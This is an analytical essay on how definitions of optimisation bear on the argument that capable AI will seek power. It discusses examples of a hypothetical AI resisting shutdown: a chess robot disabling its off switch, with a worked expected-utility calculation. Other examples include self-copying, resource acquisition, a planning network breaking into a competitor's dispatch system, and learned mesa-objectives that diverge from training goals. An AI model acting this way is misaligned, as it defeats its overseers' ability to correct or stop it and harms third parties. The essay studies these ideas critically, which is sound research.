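# Wider definitions of optimisation and whether they support claims that AI will seek power

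## The power-seeking argument and the utility maximiser it assumes

The power-seeking argument in AI safety is that a sufficiently capable AI system will tend to gather resources, resist shutdown and otherwise extend its control over its surroundings, even if nobody designed it to do so and its goal looks harmless. The argument took shape in the late 2000s. Its early versions described an idealised agent that gives every possible outcome a numerical score and always picks the action with the best average score. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers do not build that way. Whether the argument still applies to them is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what it means for a system to "optimise" something.

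Without any mathematics, the argument has four steps:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems, and those systems will pursue goals.
2. Power helps with most goals. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, so that money, computing hardware and simply staying in operation all count towards it.
3. Capable systems will therefore tend to seek power, that is, to act so as to gain or keep it.
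4. People want to keep power too, including the power to correct a machine or switch it off. A system that seeks power for the sake of a goal they do not share may come into conflict with them.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, including power, are useful for most final goals. Its classic early statement is Omohundro (2008), *The Basic AI Drives*, which describes "drives" as tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that the robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it scores actions by the chess they lead to and it can't play once it is off. By the same reasoning, it has reason to break into other machines to copy itself, and to acquire space,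 time, energy and matter, since more of these would help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the shutdown argument to a single conditional about chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea "instrumental convergence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which credits Omohundro with the underlying idea. Bostrom lists several convergent aims: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Achieving these would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, so he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and an agent can have instrumental reasons to do something without feeling one, as most people do when they file a tax return.

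Bostrom's thesis has conditions that summaries often omit. The argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. For an agent that cannot easily acquire resources, or that has equally powerful competitors, acquiring more may not be worth the effort.

The thesis itself also has a gap. Money is useful for most purposes, but predicting that a given agent will seek it requires a further premise connecting what the agent does to what would serve its goal. The idealised agent of the early papers satisfies this premise by definition, because it always does whatever serves its goal best. Later authors have tried to prove parts of the thesis as theorems, and philosophers have questioned how widely it applies.

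### Expected utility

An agent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of the outcomes it might lead to, each multiplied by its probability under that option. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins today. If it plays as usual, there is a 50% chance that an operator switches it off at noon, after 4 wins. Otherwise it plays until evening and wins 10. The expected utility of playing as usual is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. If the robot instead spends its first hour disabling the switch, it has time for one fewer win but is certain to win 9 games. Since 9 is more than 7, a utility maximiser disables the switch.

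If the chance of a shutdown falls to one in ten, playing as usual is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4, and the same maximiser leaves the switch alone. The break-even point is a chance of one in six. So maximisation alone does not produce resistance to shutdown. The result also depends on the cost of resisting, the chance of a shutdown, and a utility function that counts games and gives no weight to what the operator wants.

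Maximisation does add a reason to keep using resources after the goal has almost certainly been met. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then to check again. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but the agent carries on if no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent that stopped once it was 99% sure would not behave like this. In this example, the argument for unlimited acquisition depends on the agent never settling for "good enough", which is a much stronger property than having a goal.

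### The coherence argument

The usual reason given for expecting an AI system to maximise expected utility is the coherence argument, according to which an agent that does not do so exposes itself to sure losses.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with pizza. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom pizza, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then swaps for free to onion and again to mushroom, which leaves him with the slice he started with and one penny less. In another example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. No single exchange rate between apples and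 oranges is consistent with all three trades.

A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern connects such cases to utility. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, its choices match those of some expected-utility maximiser:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in circles, as the pizza buyer's do.
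- Independence: if it prefers one option to another, it still does when both come with the same chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: no outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every gamble that risks it, however favourable the odds.

The coherence argument adds that violating these conditions leads to avoidable losses. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critical essay that rejects this premise, sets out the rest of the argument: sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue strategies that are worse than an available alternative, so it will be possible to represent them as maximising expected utility. This conclusion is only about outward behaviour. Yudkowsky says that a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as his budget allows will act as if he had put a consistent price on a life, whether or not he ever thinks of a figure. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes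 too much computation, but adds that a machine much more intelligent than people might still look coherent to them because they could not spot its mistakes.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects the argument. Riley Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute identifies three claims that Bales denies: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Bales disputes the second claim by pointing out that nobody has constructed a sure-loss argument for continuity. The nearest attempt shows only that some agents would give up a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss. He also does not think that competitive pressure will remove every exploitable flaw. Company boards decide by majority vote, which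 can generate circular preferences, yet companies survive in ruthless markets. A circular preference harms an agent only if somebody else knows about it and can offer the trades, and removing all such flaws takes computation and effort that could be used elsewhere. Bostrom had already conceded that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker. Bales does not reject the weaker claim that pressure towards competence may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility without getting them all the way there.

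That weaker claim may be enough for many purposes. The objection that we can't predict what a maximiser will do is more damaging, because it applies even if the rest of the coherence argument succeeds.

### The triviality problem

Any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah built an influential objection on this fact, although, as Grace (2021) notes, others had observed it before him. The construction is short. Take any system and let h* be the complete history of what actually happens, including everything the system does. Define a utility function U over histories as follows:

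U(h*) = 1, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h.

The system's behaviour brings about h*, which scores 1, and no alternative could have scored higher. The system is therefore a perfect maximiser of U. (Where chance plays a part, give 1 to every history that the system's behaviour might lead to, and its expected utility is again 1.)

This works for a rock. If the rock lies on a hillside for a thousand years, U gives 1 to that history. If a geologist carries it off in the second year, a different U gives 1 to that history instead, and the rock maximises this one just as perfectly. The rock would do nothing to stop a geologist in either case. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes more generally that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour, so it does not logically require that behaviour to be directed at a goal.

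Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to his essay, distinguishes this robot from one that maximises the probability of its twitching, or the time it spends twitching. Shah agrees that the second kind would be dangerous. It would have a use for spare parts and a reason to guard its power supply. The robot that just twitches has neither, although both are expected-utility maximisers and might move identically for a while.

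The same trick works on the pizza example. If the buyer's utility function rates a slice of pineapple highly at one o'clock, onion at two and mushroom at three, it is sensible for him to spend a penny switching between them. A critic can call his preferences circular only by assuming that the time of day does not matter to him. We therefore cannot predict anything about an agent from calling it an "expected-utility maximiser" until we restrict its utility function.

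A defender of the power-seeking argument can reply that nobody would build an AI system with preferences over exact histories. Developers train systems to get results, and such training penalises going round in circles. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction depend on the premise that training produces systems that care about outcomes in the world, and no coherence theorem supplies that premise. In the reply to Shah's essay, the author accepts that being a maximiser does not make a system goal-directed, but contends that if an observer would do well to model a system as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to that observer. The test is then whether a utility function is useful for predicting the system's behaviour, and often it is not, even though one always exists.

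### Neural networks, policies and agents

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetical operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns numbers that encode an image or a passage of text into numbers that encode an answer. Developers set the parameters by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. In training by gradient descent, a program runs the network on examples and uses a formula called the loss to measure how bad the outputs are. It then calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss, moves every parameter a little that way, and repeats the process many times. In reinforcement learning, a related method, the system takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and the adjustments make actions that led to high reward more likely.

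Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next fragment of a text. To make one act as an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program that gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is finished.

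Nothing in this arrangement has to be a utility function. The loss and the reward are part of the training procedure, and the finished network can run without them. It may have learned something that works like a goal, but we can't infer that from how its developers made it.

Omohundro thought his argument applied to systems of any architecture. His 2008 talk expressly included neural networks, because he thought every goal-seeking system faces the same pressures. He expected a system able to modify itself to look for its own irrationalities, remove those it could fix without using too many resources, and end up close to a rational economic agent with an explicit utility function. This assumes that the system already has goals definite enough to guide its changes to itself. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes a network in response to a training score, regardless of any preferences the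 network may have.

### Carlsmith's restatement

One response is to make the argument without the maximiser. Carlsmith (2021), *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has as one of its stated aims to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization". Carlsmith instead describes a system that beats the best people at tasks that bring real influence, such as scientific research or persuasion. The system plans towards objectives using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to show how having power would help its plans. His central hypothesis is that agents of this kind will by default have instrumental reasons to gain and keep power.

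A system counts as a planner if it comes close enough to planning that predictions based on its plans are accurate. It does not need an explicit objective function or consistent preferences. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, counts as a planner, but a thermostat does not.

Carlsmith builds a six-premise case around this hypothesis, from the feasibility of such systems and the incentives to deploy them, through the difficulty of making them safe, to a permanent loss of human control. In 2021 he put the probability of the whole sequence by 2070 at roughly 5%, and a year later at more than 10%, though he called the estimate subjective and highly unstable. The restatement avoids the triviality problem, because a rock does not plan. But it no longer tries to derive power-seeking from rationality alone, so its proponents have to show that trained networks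 will plan in this way, for objectives that power would serve.

An expected-utility maximiser ranks outcomes, keeps the same ranking from one situation to the next, takes account of where its actions lead, and never accepts less than the best available option. A system can have some of these properties without the others, and Carlsmith's version of the power-seeking argument suggests that the argument does not need all of them. Which properties does the argument use, and do weaker definitions of optimisation include them?

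## Optimisation as reaching a target despite disturbances

An expected-utility maximiser gets results that would rarely come about by chance. So do many systems that contain no ranking of outcomes, which suggests defining optimisation by its results, whatever mechanism produces them. Yudkowsky has tried to do this by measuring how improbable the result was. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint instead asks whether the system would still have reached the result if something had interfered.

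### Measuring how improbable an outcome is

The calculation in Yudkowsky (2008), *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. It also needs a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, which may just mean counting them. We count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened. If they are a small fraction of everything that could have happened, the system hit a small target:

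Optimisation power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose four coins lie in a row and a robot prefers more heads to fewer. There are 16 possible arrangements.

| Heads showing | Arrangements at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 of 16 | 4 bits |
| 3 | 5 of 16 | 1.68 bits |
| 2 | 11 of 16 | 0.54 bits |
| 1 | 15 of 16 | 0.09 bits |
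| 0 | 16 of 16 | 0 bits |

Every extra bit halves the size of the target. Twenty coins all showing heads would score 20 bits, because a random arrangement would be all heads about once in a million tries.

The score depends heavily on the ranking. If thirty coin tosses give a random-looking sequence, we could claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, and the sequence would then score the full 30 bits, which is the triviality problem again. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about what a mind wants has to shorten our description of what we observe. Stating a preference for one random-looking sequence takes as long as stating the sequence, so it doesn't shorten the description. Even if a coin always lands heads, we have no reason to say that something wanted heads, since "it always lands heads" is just as short and predicts just as well. He thinks it is useful to describe a system as optimising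 when we can disturb it so much that we can't predict its intermediate steps, yet can still predict a narrow final outcome.

The score also depends on what we think would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, explicitly represents this as a default probability distribution over outcomes. If the four coins are weighted so that each lands heads nine times in ten, four heads will come up about 66% of the time without any help, and so will score 0.6 bits instead of 4.

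An outcome can score highly without being strong evidence that an optimiser produced it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if every optimiser that might be present achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

The more serious limitation for the power-seeking argument is that the score describes only the finished outcome. One person might lay out twenty coins heads up and leave, while another might stay and turn back any coin that a passer-by flips. Both outcomes score 20 bits, but only the second person responds to interference, which is what the shutdown argument is about.

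### Flint's definition

Flint (2020), in *The Ground of Optimization*, builds the response to interference into the definition. It uses three terms:

- The configuration space is the set of all the ways in which the parts of a system could be arranged.
- The target set is a small set of configurations that the system tends to move towards.
- The basin of attraction is the larger set of configurations from which it tends to get there.

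An optimising system tends to move towards the same target set from anywhere in its basin of attraction, even if it is disturbed along the way.

Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The target set contains the arrangements of the chamber's contents that include a house matching the blueprint. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. But the system can't recover if the atoms in the chamber are scrambled so thoroughly that no builders are left.

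The system here is everything in the chamber, including both the bricks and the builders. Flint does not assume that one part of the system optimises another, and the definition does not refer to preferences, beliefs or a goal represented inside the system. It therefore assumes much less than utility maximisation does. Yudkowsky's measure, by contrast, starts with an agent and its preferences.

Flint proposes three ways of describing how a system optimises. One is robustness, which means how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. A self-driving car may cope with being moved to another part of the road, but not with changes to critical code in its computer.

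Duality is the extent to which we can separate the thing that optimises from the thing it acts on. A robot moving a vase is highly dual. We can move the vase almost anywhere and the robot will adjust, but a small change to the robot may stop it completely.

Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can leave the system optimising but for a different target. Altering a few memory cells might make the robot carry the vase to another room. No comparable change to a ball rolling down a valley will make it roll somewhere else. (Turner and Tadepalli use the same word in their power-seeking theorems for a related property of decision procedures.)

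### A program that recovers from interference

The standard example is a short program for finding the square root of two by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It looks for the lowest point of the function

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

This function is zero when x is the square root of two and positive on either side of it. The program starts with the guess x = 1, computes the slope 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of the slope. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program repeats this until the slope is almost zero. Each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error when x is close to the answer.

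Suppose somebody overwrites the current guess with 10 while the program is running. The slope at 10 is 3,920, so the next guess is 10 − 3.92 = 6.08. The next two are 5.23 and 4.70, and the program continues down to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if we changed a central variable halfway through, and Flint thinks this difference separates optimisation algorithms from other code.

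He writes that the starting guess can be any number whatsoever. For this particular code, that is too generous, as we can check by following the arithmetic:

| Value written over the guess | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 10 | The guess returns to 1.414 |
| 0 | The slope is zero, so the program stops and leaves 0 as its answer |
| −10 | The guess settles at −1.414, the negative root |
| 20 | The first step overshoots to −11.84, and the guess settles at −1.414 |
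| 23 | Each step overshoots by more than the last, and the guess grows without limit |

The program returns to the positive root from any value between 0 and about 15.9. It never recovers from values beyond about 22.4 in either direction. It counts as recovering from −10 if the target set contains both roots, but not if it contains only the positive one. So even for this program, "robust" means little until we specify the disturbance and the target set.

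The program is also easy to retarget. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the line that computes the slope makes it find the square root of three. But other small changes break it, such as setting the step size to zero, which stops the guess from moving.

### What qualifies and what does not

A ball in a valley is an optimising system. Its basin of attraction is the set of places in the valley where we could put it, and its target set is the bottom. If we push it to one side or change its speed, it still rolls to the bottom. But it is robust to very little else. For example, it would stop rolling if we reshaped it into a cube.

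Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target is the same, but the system can now reach it despite many more disturbances, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. However, one altered bit in the robot's code might disable it, or reverse the sign in a calculation so that it carries the ball to the top. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and a system can become more robust to some disturbances but less robust to others.

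A tree also qualifies. Flint considers a sealed region 100 metres across, containing soil, air and a single tree. The target set is every arrangement in which the tree has reached its full size. There are many of these, because the branches can divide in many ways, but they are a tiny fraction of the ways in which the same atoms could be arranged. If we cut off a branch, the tree ends up with a different shape but still grows to full size. It can even grow back from the base after we cut through the trunk. No part of the tree optimises the rest. Even its DNA does not, because each cell has its own copy and DNA does nothing without the cell around it.

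According to Flint, a billiard table with the balls in motion is not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite in orbit is not one either, because if it is nudged it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

The bottle cap example comes from the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, who used it against definitions that count something as optimising for a goal if the goal would be met less well without it. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and without it the water would probably end up elsewhere, so these definitions count the cap as an optimiser. Flint's definition doesn't, because the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set. Both consist of the arrangements in which the water is already inside. If one water molecule is outside, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

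Filan later described the opposite problem in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, which adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of responsibility. In the thought experiment, a person chooses to do something that a hidden backup mechanism would have made her do anyway. An optimiser with such a backup makes no difference to the outcome, so comparing the world with and without it wrongly suggests that it isn't optimising. Flint's definition seems to handle this case because it applies to the whole system, which the backup makes more robust.

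Filan also asked about his liver, since he could not earn money without it, but it would be absurd to say that it optimises his bank balance. Flint agrees that a person earning money within an economy is an optimising system, but denies that we can always identify which part is responsible. He thinks asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether a star or its planet is doing the orbiting. In the discussion of the essay, Filan replied that a liver does optimise for the conditions it keeps stable in the body, and that his question had only been about income.

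Flint sorts these cases into three tiers. A program that identifies faces by running a feed-forward neural network, which passes values through its layers once from input to output, is an AI system but not an optimising system. A tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. A robot whose goal is to move a ball to a particular place is both. The middle tier is open to dispute. One commenter pointed out that a tree responds to light and water and drops its leaves for the season, and that the whole tree could still be an agent without a separate part in charge.

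### Where to draw the boundary around a neural network

The first case is a trained network alone, computing one output from one input. Flint's example is a face recogniser, and he concludes that it does not meet the definition. Arguably it does in a limited sense, because if we add a little noise to the values in the middle layers, the network will often still produce the right name, so many starting points lead to one result. But this robustness lasts only as long as the calculation. If somebody then changes the name on the screen, the network does not correct it. The same is true of a language model that produces one fragment of text and stops.

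A training run is a different system, which includes the training program and the examples as well as the network. Suppose an engineer pauses the run, adds random noise to the parameters and starts it again. The loss jumps and, if there was not too much noise, begins to fall as before. The run may finish with different parameters, just as the damaged tree finishes with different branches, but they will still be in the target set of low-loss settings. So a training run is an optimising system, for much the same reason as the square-root program.

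We can infer almost nothing from this about how the finished network will behave. The training run for a face recogniser qualifies as easily as one for an agent. Either run's target is a property of the network's parameters, and moving towards it is no evidence that the network will later move anything in the outside world towards a target of its own.

A language model can be run in a loop with tools and given the task of making a piece of software pass all its tests. The system consists of the model, the program that runs the loop, the computer and the text of the task. If a colleague deletes a file that the model has just written, the next test will fail with an error about the missing file, and a competent model will write it again. Many starting states of the software lead to the small set in which every test passes, so this system can qualify as an optimising system even though the network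 alone does not. We can also retarget it by changing a few words of the task. Its robustness depends on the model. If the model stops after one unexpected error, the basin of attraction is small.

Whether the parameters are part of an optimising system therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we draw it wide enough to include people, an accounting program and its accountant together form an optimising system whose target is correct accounts, but nobody would worry about the program on that basis.

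The boundary also determines what counts as a disturbance. An operator who switches off the AI is disturbing the system if it consists of only the model and its tools, but if the system includes the operator, the shutdown is part of the system's own behaviour. The claim that an AI system will seek power over people needs a boundary between the system and those people. Flint's definition was meant to work without one, so anyone who uses it in the power-seeking argument has to add the boundary and then show that the system is robust to what people do. The coding agent's ability to replace a deleted file does not show that it is robust to shutdown, because it may have no way of restarting itself. In a comment on Flint's essay, Shah based a short argument for AI risk on the possibility that more robust systems would withstand attempts to turn them off.

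### Attractors, pandemics and agents

Mathematicians who study dynamical systems, meaning anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, use the word "attractor" for a set of states that a system approaches from a wide range of starting points. Flint acknowledges in the essay that his definition is very close to this concept.

In her review of the essay, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy goes further and considers the clause about disturbances redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin of attraction can't stop it from reaching the target. Flint had written that he did not know whether the theory covered attractors that operate along only some of a system's dimensions, as with the ball in the valley, and Kosoy answers that such attractors are completely standard.

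The overlap with existing mathematics helps to expose one mistake in Flint's account. He gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating path that forms an attractor, but elsewhere says that a satellite is not an optimising system. The second claim is correct for an idealised satellite, because nearby orbits do not converge on its orbit. Otherwise, the lack of novelty is only a minor problem. *Defining optimization*, an entry in a wiki kept by the research group Dovetail, accepts that attractors count as optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class.

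Kosoy's more important objection is that the definition omits learning. She argues that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition without this condition would count pandemics and runaway global warming among the dangers of optimisation, because bacteria optimise for infection and runaway warming optimises for higher temperatures. These risks have little in common with the risk from AI and need different solutions.

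A commenter had already raised a similar case with Flint, asking whether adding a large black hole turns a galaxy into a system that optimises for a bigger one. Flint said it does, but conceded that his definition was not yet a good account of agency.

One could treat unfamiliar environments as another kind of disturbance. Kosoy's agent would then be an optimising system with extremely broad robustness, and a rolling ball would be one with very little. I think this is a sensible way to combine the two ideas, but it does not justify inferring power-seeking from Flint's definition, because that inference requires broad robustness and a system can satisfy the definition without it. Unlike warming, an agent that can learn might look for a new way to continue when somebody blocks the old one. In an unfamiliar situation, the new way might involve money or computers that the agent had never needed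 before.

Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system that optimises but is not an agent, since Flint's example for the middle tier is a tree. She accepts that people don't design all dangerous systems as agents. But she says agency can arise without anyone designing it, and is hard to avoid in a system powerful enough to matter.

Some systems seem to optimise without meeting Flint's definition. A program could minimise (x² − 2)² by algebra. It would set the slope 4x(x² − 2) equal to zero, get the candidates 0 and plus or minus the square root of two, and keep the ones where the function is lowest. The program doesn't make a series of improving guesses, and it will probably give a wrong answer if we alter a number halfway through. A commenter used one-shot solvers like this to object that Flint's definition requires time. Flint called the case fascinating and asked why needing time was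 a problem. The commenter replied that an ordinary optimisation problem is to find the best value of something, with no mention of time, so it would be surprising if the definition had to mention it.

This matters for AI because a network might produce an excellent plan in one pass and still fail Flint's test. The plan could include copying software to other machines or taking control of an account, and it could do harm if a person or a simple program carried it out.

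### How small is a small target?

The target set must be small compared with the basin of attraction, but the definition gives no way to measure either. One commenter imagined adding dummy variables to a system and resetting them all to zero at every step. The basin of attraction can then be as large as we like while the target stays the same size. A program that clears an 8-bit variable reduces 256 possible states to one, which counts as 8 bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's formula if we suppose that the program prefers zero. Clearing a 64-bit variable is also easy, but it counts as 64 bits, more than three times the score of the 20-coin example. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description of the system, but admitted that different observers might still disagree about which description is simplest.

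The bottle cap shows that some of these choices are harmless. Another reader proposed including the positions outside the bottle in the basin of attraction, which makes the target set smaller than the basin, as the definition requires. An ordinary cap still doesn't count as an optimising system, since the water outside doesn't tend to go in. A cap that lets molecules in but not out would count, because the water would gradually collect in the bottle. The result for the cap therefore depends on how the water behaves, whereas the result for the satellite depends on which target is chosen. The same reader pointed out that drag slowly brings a satellite down, so it is an optimising system if the target is a heap of scrap on the Earth's surface.

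Other readers objected to having a target set at all. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has a direction but no destination, and Flint's own example of a growing bank balance has no upper limit. These readers suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states, so that an optimising system would be one that keeps moving up the ranking. Dovetail's *Optimization* defines the term in much this way. Flint worried that this would bring back the triviality problem, because every system would qualify under some ranking. A commenter replied with the example of a rock in a box. If we move the rock out of the box, it stays where we put it, so only a ranking that treats all states alike would fit. Flint agreed that this case should count as zero optimisation, and he became more open to rankings, provided there was a way to measure how tightly a ranking constrains the system's behaviour.

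Flint argues that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system, even though it tends towards disorder. By the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system tends towards maximum entropy, in which matter and energy are spread out almost evenly. This is not a small target, because almost all possible arrangements of the universe's particles are already at or near maximum entropy. The builders' chamber also decays eventually, once its power source runs out, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside supply of power or considering only what the system does up to a certain time.

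The reply depends on counting arrangements of particles. A metal bar with one hot end settles to an even temperature, and if we instead describe the bar by its temperature at each point, an even temperature is a very small target. Counting particle arrangements can also exclude systems that Flint would want to include. A commenter considered fungal spores growing in a sealed box of soil and air. Entropy rises as they grow, so more particle arrangements match the final state, with a grown mushroom and its waste heat, than match the starting state. The system therefore moves towards a larger set, although the mushroom seems as good an example of optimisation as a tree.

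Death can also look like a target, a point raised in the discussion of Krakovna and Kumar (2021), *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that all update together. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Krakovna and Kumar used it to define Flint's robustness and retargetability precisely.

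Their version of the bottle cap is a block, a square of four live cells that stays the same if left alone. If we delete one cell, it has three live neighbours and comes back at the next step, so the block repairs itself. But if we add a live cell against one side, the overcrowded cells die and the board is empty four steps later.

If a few scattered live cells are added to an empty board in the Game of Life, they die at once and the board is empty again. In this respect an empty board is more robust than a block, and it seems to be an optimising system whose target is to have no live cells. Krakovna and Kumar realised that the same reasoning would make every finite pattern an optimising system, because any pattern is unaffected by stray cells that die before they reach it. They thought this uninteresting and revised the post. The revision is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about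 which disturbances count, and Flint's definition leaves that judgement to the person applying it.

As of 2026 there is no agreed formal definition of an optimising system. *Defining optimization* says this and lists attractors, bottle caps and trivial targets among the difficult cases. Dovetail adds that researchers also disagree about the informal idea. Anyone who calls an AI system a strong optimiser in Flint's sense therefore has to specify the boundary, the target and the disturbances, and then check whether the system recovers from those disturbances.

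## Two stricter tests: search inside the system and prediction from a goal

A tree and a rolling ball both meet Flint's definition, but neither can foresee an obstacle and plan a way round it. Two narrower definitions come closer to what the power-seeking argument requires. The first covers only systems that search internally over possible actions or plans. Under the second, which is based only on behaviour, a system is goal-directed to the degree that we can predict what it does by assuming that it pursues a particular goal.

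### Search over scored options

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A navigation program meets this definition if it generates a hundred routes, estimates how long each will take and returns the fastest, but not if it looks up the route in a ready-made table, even if both methods always give the same answer.

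A bottle cap fails this test because it runs no search itself, although its designer did. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants, whose responses evolution selected in advance, don't search either, and nor do most networks that classify images.

This definition excludes some systems that meet Flint's, such as a ball in a valley. It also arguably includes the program that minimises a function by algebra, which fails Flint's test, because the program scores a short list of candidates and keeps the best.

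Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through parameter settings and scores them by the loss. The network it produces usually isn't one, but training could produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The term mesa-optimiser refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

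Each optimiser has its own objective. Programmers write the base objective, which is the loss or reward. Training, not a programmer, produces the mesa-objective, which the network's own search uses to score its options. Training keeps whatever objective worked well on the training examples, and more than one objective may have worked well.

The paper's example is a system trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. If we put the system in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children.

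They also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. The triviality problem applies to this objective, since even a bottle cap has one, but not to a mesa-objective, which belongs to a particular mechanism that a system either contains or lacks.

### Why a search might turn up power

Suppose a network plans deliveries for a company with ten vans that can together deliver 1,000 parcels a day. Its search scores each plan by the number of parcels delivered over a week. One plan is to use the ten vans every day, which scores 7,000. In another, the network spends the first day breaking into a competitor's dispatch system and then uses twenty vans for six days, which scores 12,000. If the search evaluates both plans, it returns the second.

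The network may have compared only two plans, and it doesn't need a liking for vans or a consistent ranking of every possible outcome. This assumption is therefore weaker than expected-utility maximisation, but it still connects what the system does to what would serve the goal, which is the premise that instrumental convergence lacked.

The result also depends on the objective, and it requires that the options include plans of this kind and that the network can predict their consequences. If the network scored plans over a single day, using its own vans would score 1,000 and the break-in would score nothing. If it heavily penalised anything illegal, the break-in would lose over a week as well. If it scored only the neatness of the written schedule, extra vans would not raise the score.

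Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimiser might take "extremal actions" outside its intended role. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the danger they have in mind. A network that does no search might still break into the dispatch system if training had rewarded similar actions.

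### When training would favour a search

Some tasks don't need search. For example, a short list of rules is enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become worthwhile when a network will face situations too varied for training to prepare a separate response to each.

They illustrate this with a toy model that uses Yudkowsky's bits. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend on a network that will face N kinds of situation, each needing different behaviour. Any bits spent on ready-made responses have to be divided among all N, whereas a search helps in whichever situation comes up. If it costs f(x) bits to produce a network whose search is worth x bits, the total for each situation is

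(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

and training will favour the value of x that makes this largest.

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best value of x is half a bit, because ready-made responses provide nearly 100 bits per situation and a search adds almost nothing. With 1,000 kinds, ready-made responses would provide only one bit each, so it is best to use the whole budget on a search that provides 10 bits. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and it is best read as an argument about the direction in which more kinds of situation shift the balance.

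Their second reason is that a general method for finding paths is shorter than a list of every turn in a large maze, so training that favours simple networks may favour the general method even if there is only one maze. But a penalty on running time favours ready-made responses. Gradient descent may also have trouble learning search, because it works by small improvements and part of a search algorithm may be no more useful than none.

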